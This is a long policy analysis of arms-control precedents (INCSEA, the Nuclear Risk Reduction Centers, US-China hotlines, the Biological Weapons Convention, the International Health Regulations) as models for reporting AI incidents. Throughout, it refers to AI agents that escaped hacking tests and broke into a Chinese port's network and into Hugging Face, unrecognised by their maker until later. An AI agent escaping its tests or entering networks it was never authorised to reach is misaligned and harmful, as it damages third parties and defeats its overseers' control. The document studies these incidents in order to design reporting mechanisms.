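The agreement's effect on the number of incidents is much harder to establish. No published count seems to compare the years before and after 1972. The main evidence is a 1985 remark by John Lehman, then US Navy secretary, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, that incidents had become much rarer since the 1960s and early 1970s. The remark includes no numbers, and Lehman ran one of the two navies that carried out the agreement. Better relations in the 1970s might explain some of the fall, but they can't easily explain why incidents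 were still less frequent in 1985, after several years of renewed hostility.

In 1983, Lehman said that when the Soviets repeatedly harassed American forces in a certain way, the Americans raised it at the annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. If his account is right, the reviews changed at least some behavior, though this doesn't show that they caused the whole decline.

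The reviews continued after the Cold War, with some long breaks. American and Russian delegations met in Washington in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019).

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union set up centers to watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident. The centers would also have stayed in close contact during incidents of nuclear terrorism. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, describe how negotiators narrowed the proposal, partly because the Soviet delegation wanted to limit the centers to nuclear matters. The two sides also considered staffing each center with both Americans and Soviets, but dropped the idea as impractical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide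 OK Modest Nuclear Accord*.

Under an agreement of September 1987, the United States set up a center in the State Department in Washington, and the Soviet Union set up one in the Ministry of Defense in Moscow. The centers mainly pass on notices that other agreements require and have no role in managing crises, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987). The two sides agree on the scope and format of the messages, keep them confidential unless they decide otherwise, and meet at least once a year to review how the system is working. Either side can also send other messages as a sign of good will.

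The United States used that last option on 11 September 2001. It had put its forces on high alert after the terrorist attacks, and its usual military link to Moscow was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage told Russia about the alert through the center and added, "This is not directed at Russia". The message was useful because the American government controlled its forces and could vouch for what they were doing, which it could not do for a private company's AI agent.

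In 1995, Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry that they were about to launch a weather research rocket, but the message never reached the crews who ran Russia's early-warning system. When the crews detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin and his military leaders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have reached the right people if Norway and Russia had used the Russian center. OpenAI's email to a public inbox at Services Australia similarly went astray, though the stakes were far lower. If China's foreign ministry receives AI warnings, it will need a quick way to pass them to the internet regulator and the operators of the affected network.

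Staff in Washington and Moscow test the line between them every two hours and handle most notices without senior officials' approval. In 2022–23, while Russia was at war in Ukraine, the United States sent 1,182 notices under New START, a treaty on nuclear arsenals, and received 891, close to the volume of earlier years. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, but both sides promised to keep warning each other of ballistic missile launches.

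Such figures show that the line works, but not that it has prevented a war. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centers have reduced the risk of misunderstanding, but concede that there is little public evidence of cause and effect. Treaties required most of the traffic. Between 2017 and 2022, the American center handled almost 13,000 notices under New START but only 26 under its cyber agreements with Russia and with a wider group of mostly European states. An AI channel would probably carry similarly few messages unless Washington and Beijing gave its staff something routine to exchange, perhaps the model-testing practices that Bessent mentioned in November.

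### The US-China record

The United States and China set up two channels in 1998. One was a hotline between the governments, which they activated when President Bill Clinton visited China in June. The other was the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, the model for Godek and Elmgren's AI dialogue. The 1998 agreement copied much of the US-Soviet naval agreement, including annual confidential talks. American officials avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because it recalled the Cold War.

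The maritime agreement did not include the signals that American and Soviet captains had used. Pacific navies later developed a shared code for unexpected encounters, and 21 of them, including China's, recommitted to it in 2014. Later that year the American and Chinese defense chiefs signed rules of behavior for encounters between ships, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, the two governments had a forum for discussing safety but no bilateral rules like those they later agreed for aircraft.

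The table lists the main times when the crisis lines failed, according to Elmgren and Koh.

| Year | Event | Line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US forces bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Beijing-Washington hotline | No answer |
| 2001 | Aircraft collide near Hainan | Beijing-Washington hotline | No answer |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Defense Telephone Link | Unused; China cancels several related military talks |
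| 2023 | A Chinese balloon crosses the United States | Defense Telephone Link | Unused |

After American forces shot the balloon down, a US request for a call between defense officials reportedly also failed. China did not formally suspend the defense line in 2022 or 2023, but in 2022 it cut off enough of the surrounding contacts to make the line practically useless.

China has repeatedly broken off military contacts with the United States, usually after American actions over Taiwan. The United States has also interrupted talks with a rival. It postponed the 1985 naval review with the Soviet Union for about six months after the killing of an American officer in East Germany, but the delegations then met.

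### Why Beijing leaves the phone ringing

Chinese officials are often said to object that crisis channels make risky American conduct safer for the Americans, because US commanders have less reason to avoid patrolling near China if they can rely on a telephone call to contain any accident. A Chinese paper on nuclear weapons from August 2023, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote, comes close to this argument. It puts preventing crises ahead of controlling them, and condemns the "hypocritical approach" of creating crises while calling for less nuclear risk.

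China has less to gain from rules at sea than the Soviet Union had. Soviet warships operated around the world, so the two navies needed protection from each other in many places. Disputed encounters between American and Chinese forces tend to happen near China, and the two governments disagree about what foreign forces may do in the zone that extends 200 nautical miles from a country's coast. An article for the U.S. Naval Institute argues that Washington cares most about the safety of its crews, while Beijing also wants foreign forces out of its home waters. A rule that makes encounters safer helps protect crews but may make it harder for Beijing to keep foreign forces away.

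American analysts more often say that Beijing uses talks as leverage, offering them as a reward, cutting them off to show displeasure, and asking for concessions before restoring them. The cancellations after Pelosi's visit fit this account well, since the visit had nothing to do with safety at sea. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead US forces in the region, said he believed that Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive. If he was right, some of the dangerous encounters were deliberate, and better communication would solve only part of the problem.

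The two explanations are compatible, since a government that believes a channel mainly benefits its rival will demand something for keeping it open. But neither explains very well why China signed so many agreements. The Naval Institute article suggests that the level at which an agreement is made matters. The US-Soviet naval agreement bound the two governments, while the US-China ones were only between defense ministries, which China's leaders could overrule. Gottemoeller and Zhukov add that Chinese officials are not used to routine communication without constant supervision by their superiors. In a crisis, an official without instructions may find it safest not to answer.

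Trump and Xi themselves agreed on the AI channel, so it starts with more authority than the maritime agreement had. They would still need to authorize duty officers in advance to send and answer certain messages. Otherwise a Chinese officer who receives an American warning about the port might wait for approval while the agent moves on.

Beijing could also apply its objection to AI, arguing that a promise to warn lets American companies release poorly supervised agents and leave foreign victims to deal with the damage. OpenAI's quick return to hacking tests just before the Hugging Face breach gives this argument some force. Washington could answer by requiring companies to monitor their agents, which would make the channel more acceptable to China and the warnings more reliable.

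### An agent without a flag

A navy knows which ships are its own and roughly where they are. If a destroyer cuts across another ship's bow, both captains can see who did it, and the offending ship's admiral can ask for its log. In both of the 2026 breaches, however, OpenAI recognized its own agents only well after they had broken in. A reporting duty that falls only on the owner will fail when the owner doesn't know it has anything to report.

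Another US-Soviet agreement, signed in 1989 and covering dangerous military activities, offers a better model. It has a clause on interference with command and control networks, the systems through which commanders direct their forces. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) describes the procedure. A side that detects harmful interference may inform the other. If the other side establishes that its activities are the cause, it must act quickly to stop them.

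In the port case, Chinese engineers would send Washington the addresses the agent was working from. American officials would ask companies whether the addresses were theirs, and the company responsible would shut the agent down. Neither government would have to accuse the other or prove what anyone intended. The clause makes the first message optional, which would suit a ministry that did not want to reveal a break-in.

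Finding the cause would be harder than in 1989, when a general could order his own units to check their transmitters. The US government would have to question many private companies, and the agent might be running on servers that its maker does not control. If a gang had altered an open-weight model, there might be no responsible company. If an intelligence agency had sent the agent, the agency could quietly withdraw it and say that it had found nothing.

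The naval reviews would need changes for a similar reason. A Soviet admiral could promise to punish a pilot, but an American diplomat cannot promise to punish engineers at OpenAI. Each company would have to send people who understood the incident and could change how the company ran its agents. Those people would be wary of telling a foreign government about their systems, especially if a competitor or a court might learn what they said.

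Advance notice is also difficult to apply to AI agents, because governments plan missile launches but agents' escapes are unplanned. The nearest equivalent might be a notice before a company tests how well its agents can hack, with a list of the addresses they will use. This could have helped Hugging Face, whose attackers came out of such a test. However, agents that escaped might use other addresses. A rival would also learn from the notice that an American laboratory had a new model worth testing.

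## The Biological Weapons Convention and its failed verification protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons completely but has no inspectors. Violations are harder to detect than a missile launch or a collision between warships, because a government can make a biological weapon in a building that looks like a vaccine plant. The convention's members have tried for four decades to make up for the lack of inspectors, and for a few years in the 1990s American, British and Russian experts visited each other's laboratories.

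The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. In *Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention*, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio (2025) credits it with banning an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. Almost every country is now a member, and SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190, including Comoros and Kiribati, which joined in 2025.

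### A ban that depends on purpose

Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans equipment designed to spread them for hostile purposes. Members had nine months to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use. They also may not help anyone else obtain such weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of germs in war.

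Specialists call this test the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie, an analyst who reports daily on the convention's meetings, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that everything relevant to the convention is prohibited unless a member holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The convention therefore allows a laboratory to keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine but prohibits an army from keeping a ton of it.

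The convention bans biological agents according to their purpose rather than by a list of forbidden germs, which would soon have gone out of date. The ban therefore covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet and those that someone designs with AI. But an inspector who finds anthrax in a freezer cannot call it a violation on that evidence alone, because the same anthrax could be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025) adds that the "weapon" may no longer be a physical object, since it can consist of data, design tools and repeated experiments spread over several countries.

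AI agents raise the same difficulty. The agent that broke into the Chinese port could have been looking for weak points on behalf of the port's owners, a software company or a spy agency, and its code might have been identical in all three cases.

The convention has no inspectorate mainly because the Soviet Union would not accept one. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in the late 1960s, and President Richard Nixon renounced the American biological arsenal in November 1969. Western governments accepted a treaty without inspections partly because they thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be useful on a battlefield.

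Members of the convention that suspect a violation can consult each other under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. No country used Article VI until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running a military biological program in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten council members abstained. Any of the council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto an investigation of itself.

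### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, greatly expanded its biological weapons program soon after signing. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The armed forces also ran their own laboratories.

In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air. People downwind began to die within days. When American officials asked about the outbreak in 1980, the Soviet government replied that people had eaten contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this explanation plausible because anthrax occurs in livestock.

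The dispute lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk at the time, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then went to the city with colleagues and plotted where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, a pattern that contaminated meat could not explain. The team identified 66 deaths. Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, spoke of more than 100 in a 2019 speech (*Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, New Paradigms Forum).

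The Sverdlovsk accident is the closest biological equivalent of an uncontrolled AI agent escaping from a test. No one had ordered an attack, and the victims were Soviet citizens. But an honest report would have exposed the program behind the accident, so Moscow lied about it for 13 years. A government with a secret AI hacking program would have the same reason to hide an escape, even if it had a clear duty to report it.

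The outside world learned the scale of the Soviet program from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described research on using plague and other diseases as weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and told American officials about the production of anthrax and smallpox. Satellites had photographed many of the buildings years earlier, but the photographs could not show what the people inside were trying to make.

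Yeltsin ordered an end to all offensive work in 1992. Ford complained that Russia had never properly declared that the program had ended, and that Vladimir Putin had gone back to denying it ever existed.

### Annual declarations

The convention's members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year as a confidence-building measure, and they expanded the forms in 1991. Governments are supposed to declare:

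- their highest-security laboratories and their biological defense programs
- unusual outbreaks of disease (a separate duty from outbreak reports to the World Health Organization)
- policies on publishing research, and laws that implement the convention
- offensive and defensive programs they have run since 1946
- factories that make vaccines

The duty is political, and a government that sends nothing faces no penalty. Until the 2020s, fewer than half of the members took part in any given year, and dozens of governments still send nothing. Nobody checks the forms for accuracy. The convention's support unit in Geneva, which collects and circulates them, has only a handful of staff, while the organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500.

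The Soviet Union submitted forms from the start. The early ones listed laboratories but did not mention an offensive program, and Western analysts could not tell from them which of the listed institutes were making weapons. In 1992 Russia admitted to a past offensive program on a new form for declaring such programs, but it described research and denied having stockpiled weapons. American and British officials thought the account was badly incomplete.

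When a government fills in these forms honestly, its rivals have a baseline to compare with what they find later. If a country has declared five high-security laboratories and satellite images show a sixth, other governments can ask about it. But a dishonest government can use the same forms to make a weapons laboratory look ordinary. A government could misuse regular reports on AI incidents in the same way, by admitting to many trivial escapes and leaving out the serious one.

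### Visits between rivals

After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States privately pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to let their experts in. Each side toured some of the other's sites in 1991. In September 1992 the American, British and Russian governments formalized the visits in a joint statement, which began what became known as the trilateral process.

The terms allowed the United States and Britain to visit any nonmilitary biological site in Russia at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as they respected commercial secrets. Russia would then get comparable visits to American and British sites. The three governments left visits to military sites for later, on a reciprocal basis. The table shows the main rounds, including those before the joint statement.

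| Round | Sites | What the visitors found |
|---|---|---|
| American and British experts in the Soviet Union, January 1991 | Biopreparat institutes in Leningrad, Lyubuchany, Obolensk and Koltsovo | Equipment for testing germs in the air, and hosts who gave evasive answers |
| Soviet experts in the United States, December 1991 | Fort Detrick, Dugway Proving Ground, Pine Bluff Arsenal and a vaccine plant in Pennsylvania | Former weapons sites that the Americans had shut down or converted |
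| American and British experts in Russia, October 1993 to January 1994 | Sites including Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk | Far more production capacity than ordinary vaccines or pesticides seemed to require |
| Russian experts in the United States and Britain, early 1994 | Plum Island (an animal disease laboratory), sites linked to the drug company Pfizer, and the British company Evans Medical | Commercial and veterinary work, which the Russians said still raised questions |

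The visits produced some evidence. In 1991, a staff member at the institute in Koltsovo told the visitors that scientists there were working with smallpox, and senior officials then denied it. The World Health Organization had authorized only two laboratories to keep the virus, one in Moscow and one in Atlanta. The visitors could not prove that the work was for weapons, but they learned more from the contradiction than from years of declarations.

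Alibek was on the Soviet team that toured the American sites. He later wrote that he had always assumed the United States was cheating too, and that the trip convinced him it was not. By his account, the delegation still officially reported finding signs of an American program, because his superiors needed a reason to continue their own.

The process broke down over military sites. The Russian defense ministry never let the Americans or the British into its main biological laboratories, including the one in Sverdlovsk, although these were the sites the two governments most wanted to see. Russian negotiators insisted on equal treatment and asked to visit Western military facilities, including some in other countries. American and British officials thought the visits were meant to confirm that Russia had ended an illegal program, and they had no such program to end. The Russians felt that they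 alone were being made to prove their innocence, as if they were a defeated country.

One of the Pfizer sites the Russians chose to visit was a plant in Vigo, Indiana, that the US Army had built to fill anthrax bombs in the Second World War and that Pfizer had later used to make antibiotics. The Russians treated its history as grounds for suspicion. American drug companies learned that a firm with nothing to hide could face accusations from a foreign government, and they remembered this when negotiators proposed routine visits a few years later.

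Talks about rules for military visits continued for a while without result, and by the later 1990s the process had lapsed. Yeltsin may not have had enough control over his generals to make them open their laboratories. Washington also had more urgent business, above all securing Russia's nuclear weapons. American scientists later got regular access to former Biopreparat institutes, including Koltsovo, by paying for joint research, which gave Russian scientists who badly needed the money a reason to let them in.

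This is the closest that rival powers have come to inspecting each other's biological facilities, and it happened when Russia was unusually weak and needed Western help. China does not depend on the United States in that way. If the two countries ever allowed visits to AI companies, China would almost certainly demand the same access in California that Americans got in Hangzhou. An AI company would worry, as Pfizer did, about exposing its secrets and having to answer for work it did years ago.

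### The 21 measures of VEREX

While the three governments negotiated visits, the convention's members asked a group of experts whether anyone could verify the ban. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth and examined 21 possible measures. Its mandate covered only scientific and technical questions, which let governments take part without committing themselves to inspections.

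| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of information, off-site | Watching scientific publications; watching legislation; data on transfers and production; sharing information among many countries |
| Exchange of data, off-site | Declarations; notifications |
| Remote sensing, off-site | Satellites; aircraft; ground-based surveillance |
| Inspection from outside a site | Sampling and identification; observation; auditing |
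| Exchange visits, on-site | Visits under international arrangements |
| Inspection on-site | Interviews; visual inspection; identification of key equipment; auditing; sampling and identification; medical examination |
| Continuous monitoring, on-site | Instruments; personnel |

For each measure, the experts considered what it could reveal, what it would cost and how it might expose secrets. They concluded that no single measure could reliably distinguish permitted from prohibited work. Some combinations could do more than the same measures used separately. The experts thought these combinations could increase confidence that members were keeping the treaty, but did not claim they would prove it.

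Suppose a government declares that a plant makes a vaccine for cattle. Satellite pictures show a large building with its own power supply, which proves nothing. An inspector then finds fermenters, the steel tanks in which germs grow, with ten times the capacity needed for the declared output. The manager says the plant expects to expand. An auditor compares orders for growth medium, the nutrient that germs feed on, with records of vaccine sales, and most of the medium is unaccounted for. If the workers have also been vaccinated against a human disease that cattle don't get, the combined evidence gives inspectors good reason to doubt the declaration, even though each finding might have an innocent explanation.

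Most of the combinations depend on access to the site, which the host government controls. Off-site measures need less consent but reveal less about a facility's purpose. Governments that wanted inspections could cite the study as evidence that verification was feasible, while skeptics could point out that even all 21 measures together might miss a small, well-hidden program.

### The protocol of 1995 to 2001

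In 1994 the members set up an Ad Hoc Group, which Tóth also chaired, to draft a legally binding agreement. Negotiations began in January 1995. By the spring of 2001 the text had so many disputed passages that Tóth circulated a compromise version of about 200 pages. It would have created an international organization with its own inspectors and three main tools.

Members would have had to declare the sites most relevant to the convention, such as biological defense facilities, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and places that work with certain dangerous germs. Unlike the annual forms, these declarations would have been compulsory, and the organization could have asked questions about them.

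Inspectors would have visited a random selection of the declared sites to encourage accurate declarations. These visits would have been short, involved only a few people and carried no accusation. The host could have decided how much to show. A member could also have asked for clarification of a suspicious declaration, which might have led to a further visit. Members could also have invited inspectors for technical help.

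A member with serious suspicions could have requested an investigation of a particular facility, declared or not, or of an area where germs might have been released. An outbreak like the one in Sverdlovsk would have been a natural reason to request one. The organization's executive council would have had to approve facility investigations, so that members could not easily use them to harass each other.

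On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. He argued that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons. He also said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Some developing countries hoped to use the protocol to loosen export controls, and the Bush administration feared that it would weaken them.

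Supporters of the protocol, including America's European allies, replied that it was never meant to catch every violator. They argued that a government with a secret program would have to keep it out of every declared site or maintain a cover story that could survive a visit at short notice. Either would be riskier and more expensive than leaving the program off a form. They also noted that chemical companies already accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that several governments had run trial visits at biological sites without losing secrets.

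The first American objection was partly right. Random visits went only to sites that governments had themselves declared, and hosts could refuse inspectors access to parts of those sites. But the visits were weak partly because American negotiators, with strong encouragement from the drug industry, had worked for years to limit what inspectors could see. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Mahley's first objection would have greatly strengthened his second.

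The worry about national security had a specific basis. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed several secret American biological defense projects, including one in which the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The government said the projects were legal because their purpose was defensive, but a foreign inspector would have found that hard to confirm. The general purpose criterion permits such work if the intention is defensive, and a rival has little reason to believe that it is.

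Shortly afterwards, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biological defense laboratory. The protocol was not designed for cases like this, in which one person misuses material that his job allows him to handle.

The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so the American refusal stopped it. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025) points out that the group could otherwise have continued, as some delegations wanted. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the conference discussing the proposal broke up without agreement. Members met regularly in the following years but did not negotiate on verification. In *Remarks to the 2021 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties*,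 Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins (2021) said efforts to strengthen the convention had been "treading water" for two decades.

### The working group since 2022

The convention's members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they created a working group on verification and six other topics, including confidence-building, scientific developments and help for poorer countries. The group had 60 working days over four years, and the members hoped it would finish by the end of 2025.

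When the December 2025 session closed, delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report and had reached page 21 of 29. The annual meeting of members that followed lasted a day. Since 2022, Russia's objections to the rules on observer participation had limited these meetings to little more than setting dates, and this time the members could not adopt an agenda.

The group made better progress in 2026. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, had passages of the draft colored green if delegates had formally agreed to them and yellow if they had agreed only in informal talks. The two colors covered about 75 percent of the text after the February session and 93.5 percent after the August one, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). These figures overstate the progress, because the remaining passages are the hardest to agree on. Any member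 can also withdraw its agreement to a green passage if the whole report fails. On the first day in August, several delegations refused to confirm text they had accepted in private, and Meyer told them he was "really disappointed".

The draft would only have the next review conference, in 2027, set up another group to discuss a verification system. In February the American delegation wanted this group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy them. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some would include Article X, under which members cooperate on peaceful uses of biology. Delegates also disagreed about the phrase "possible legally-binding measures". The 2022 conference had chosen it to avoid prejudging the matter, but critics object that no effective verification system is voluntary. Others would combine binding and voluntary measures. In August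 the United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding".

The oldest dispute is about trade. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that could help someone make weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, describes this dispute in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) and lists it among the most contested subjects of the August session. China similarly complains about limits on access to AI chips.

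The United States and China also disagreed over a sentence in the draft that mentioned the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, a set of principles for responsible scientists that a Chinese university developed with American and other partners. The American delegation proposed deleting the reference. China replied that it had already agreed to weaken "endorse" to "acknowledge" and would not make further concessions. If the two governments can't agree on how to refer to voluntary guidelines for scientists, they may take a long time to agree on a definition of a dangerous AI model.

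A scientific advisory panel might be the most useful new body for dealing with AI. Up to 25 experts would report to the members on new developments, and temporary groups could study urgent subjects at 60 days' notice, or sooner if their members agreed. Meyer opened the August session by citing reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not found in nature. But delegates still disagreed about who could set up a temporary group. Some wanted only review conferences to have this power, but these take place every five years, long enough for new AI models to become obsolete.

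The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie reports that most delegations support the package and that Iran and Russia have raised most of the objections. Under the consensus rule, a single objection can block the package. He also reports that individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better, and he considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice.

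### Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the ban by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised the convention's members. The United States had rejected the protocol in 2001 and avoided the subject since, but it now seemed to want verification.

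The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no plan to go with it. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a specialist's blog post, finds no explanation in the speech of what the system would verify or how AI would contribute. Trump also blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the Covid-19 pandemic in the same passage. Beijing, which rejects the theory that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory, could easily suspect that the system was meant to investigate China.

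Responsible Statecraft reported that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the idea "brilliant". The praise did not commit Russia to anything, because there was no text to accept or reject. Three months later, Russia's objections kept the annual meeting from adopting an agenda.

The fullest official explanation came at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, advertised in UNODA's flyer *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025). Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, said AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early and trace their source, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. His closing paragraph mentioned verification and called for "new thinking", but did not connect verification with AI.

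Officials from three other departments then described further uses of AI, mostly in medicine and defense. An audience member asked how anyone would prepare AI for verification, show that it worked and keep people's confidence in it. According to The Trench, the speakers sidestepped the questions.

Outside experts have tried to fill in the missing details. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to, but could improve how they collect, compare and interpret information. NTI, which welcomed Trump's announcement and was already planning its own pilot project, recommends using AI to look for signs of high-risk or illicit activity in research and development.

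Of the measures on the VEREX list, AI could mainly strengthen information monitoring. A program could compare every published paper with trade data and declarations in dozens of languages, which no human staff could do. It might detect that an institute had stopped publishing on a dangerous virus but kept buying the supplies for growing it. The explanation might be a weapon, a commercial secret or a rejected manuscript. Somebody would still have to ask the institute, and perhaps visit it, and the convention gives no one the right to do so.

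A state with something to hide could also feed the system false information. A program trained on the Soviet Union's declarations would have classified Biopreparat as a normal drug business. It is hard to see why China or Russia would trust an accusation based on the output of an American model whose training they could not examine. The members would probably have to agree on the data and let each government run the analysis itself before a rival would accept the results.

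Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, accepts most of the technical doubts but thinks the convention's supporters should treat the speech as a political opening. He suggests that the United States could give poorer countries American AI tools for preparing their declarations and for medical research. This would fit Trump's wish to export American technology and might lead more governments to submit declarations. It would not verify anything, but more complete declarations would give any later verification system more information.

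Fluegel warned in December 2025 that the opportunity was already fading for lack of action. When the working group opened its August 2026 session, it had received one working paper, written by Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities.

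## The International Health Regulations and their rule for reporting outbreaks

Almost every member of the Biological Weapons Convention has also agreed to report outbreaks of disease under the International Health Regulations, a legally binding agreement. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, revised the regulations in 2005, and the revised version took effect in June 2007. A government that reports an outbreak is not admitting that it broke a ban, so it has less to fear from the regulations than from weapons inspectors.

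The 1969 version covered only three diseases, as Baker and Fidler (2006) point out in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. SARS, a new and deadly lung disease, was not one of them, so the regulations did not oblige China to report it when it began to spread in the south of the country in late 2002. The negotiators of the 2005 version therefore needed a rule that covered diseases nobody had seen yet. Negotiators on AI have a similar problem, because they cannot list everything a future agent might do.

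Under the 2005 rule, a government must report any event on its territory that may become a "public health emergency of international concern". Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The rule applies whatever the cause, including natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. If the technician in the earlier example made a virus with a chatbot's help and infected himself, his government might have to report the infection, but it would not have to report his conversations with the chatbot alone.

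### The four questions

Officials use Annex 2 to decide what to report. Its current text is in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024). Officials first check for smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. The government must report even a single case of any of these diseases.

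For any other event that might concern other countries, including one with an unknown cause, officials answer four questions. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO. Otherwise, according to WHO's flowchart, officials reassess the event when they have more information. If they know too little to answer, they should still keep WHO informed and consult it.

The table applies the four questions to a 2016 case of Lassa fever in Germany, in a patient who had worked at a hospital in Togo. Lassa is on a second list of diseases, along with cholera and Ebola, for which officials must always answer the four questions. The answers shown are one reading of what German officials knew at the time.

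| Question | Examples of what counts as yes | Lassa fever in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | A high death rate, or cases among health staff | Yes. The disease can kill, and it can infect the people who care for a patient. |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | A disease that is unusual for the area | Yes. Lassa fever normally occurs in West Africa. |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Links to cases abroad, or recent international travel | Yes. The patient had come from Togo, where colleagues might also be ill. |
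| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Restrictions after similar events, or inquiries from foreign officials | Doubtful for a single imported case |

Two "yes" answers would have been enough to require a report. A German laboratory confirmed the disease on the night of 9 March and immediately told WHO, the hospital in Togo and American health officials, according to *Control measures following a case of imported Lassa fever from Togo*. Germany's national contact point sent the official report the next day. A surgeon who had treated the patient in Togo developed a fever and was evacuated to the United States on 12 March. He tested positive for Lassa fever a day later.

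The regulations allow more time than Germany took. Countries must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. But the 48-hour limit appears only in an annex on the capacities that countries have to build. During negotiations to amend the regulations, the United States, India and New Zealand proposed adding a 48-hour limit to the reporting duty, and Russia and Malaysia proposed something similar, according to WHO (2023). The adopted text does not include such a limit, so a government that is slow to assess an outbreak can delay the start of the 24-hour period.

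Each country has a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. After the first notice, the government must keep sending details such as laboratory results and the number of deaths. The rule covers a wide range of events. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* counts 24 American reports that WHO posted on a secure website. Half involved influenza, but the others included a contaminated blood thinner and an oil spill.

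### The same questions for an AI agent

The table adapts the four questions to the American company's agent in the Chinese port, at a time when the cranes are still working.

| Adapted question | Answer for the port | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is the damage serious, or could it become serious? | Yes. The agent could stop the cranes. | Nobody can say how likely it is to do so. |
| Is the agent's behavior unusual or unexpected? | Yes. Nobody told it to enter the port's network. | Nobody knows how often agents do this. |
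| Is there a significant risk to computers in other countries? | Yes. It is already in one. | Almost any agent with internet access poses some risk abroad. |
| Is there a significant risk that other governments will restrict trade or technology? | Probably. China might ban the company's products. | The answer depends on politics as much as on the incident. |

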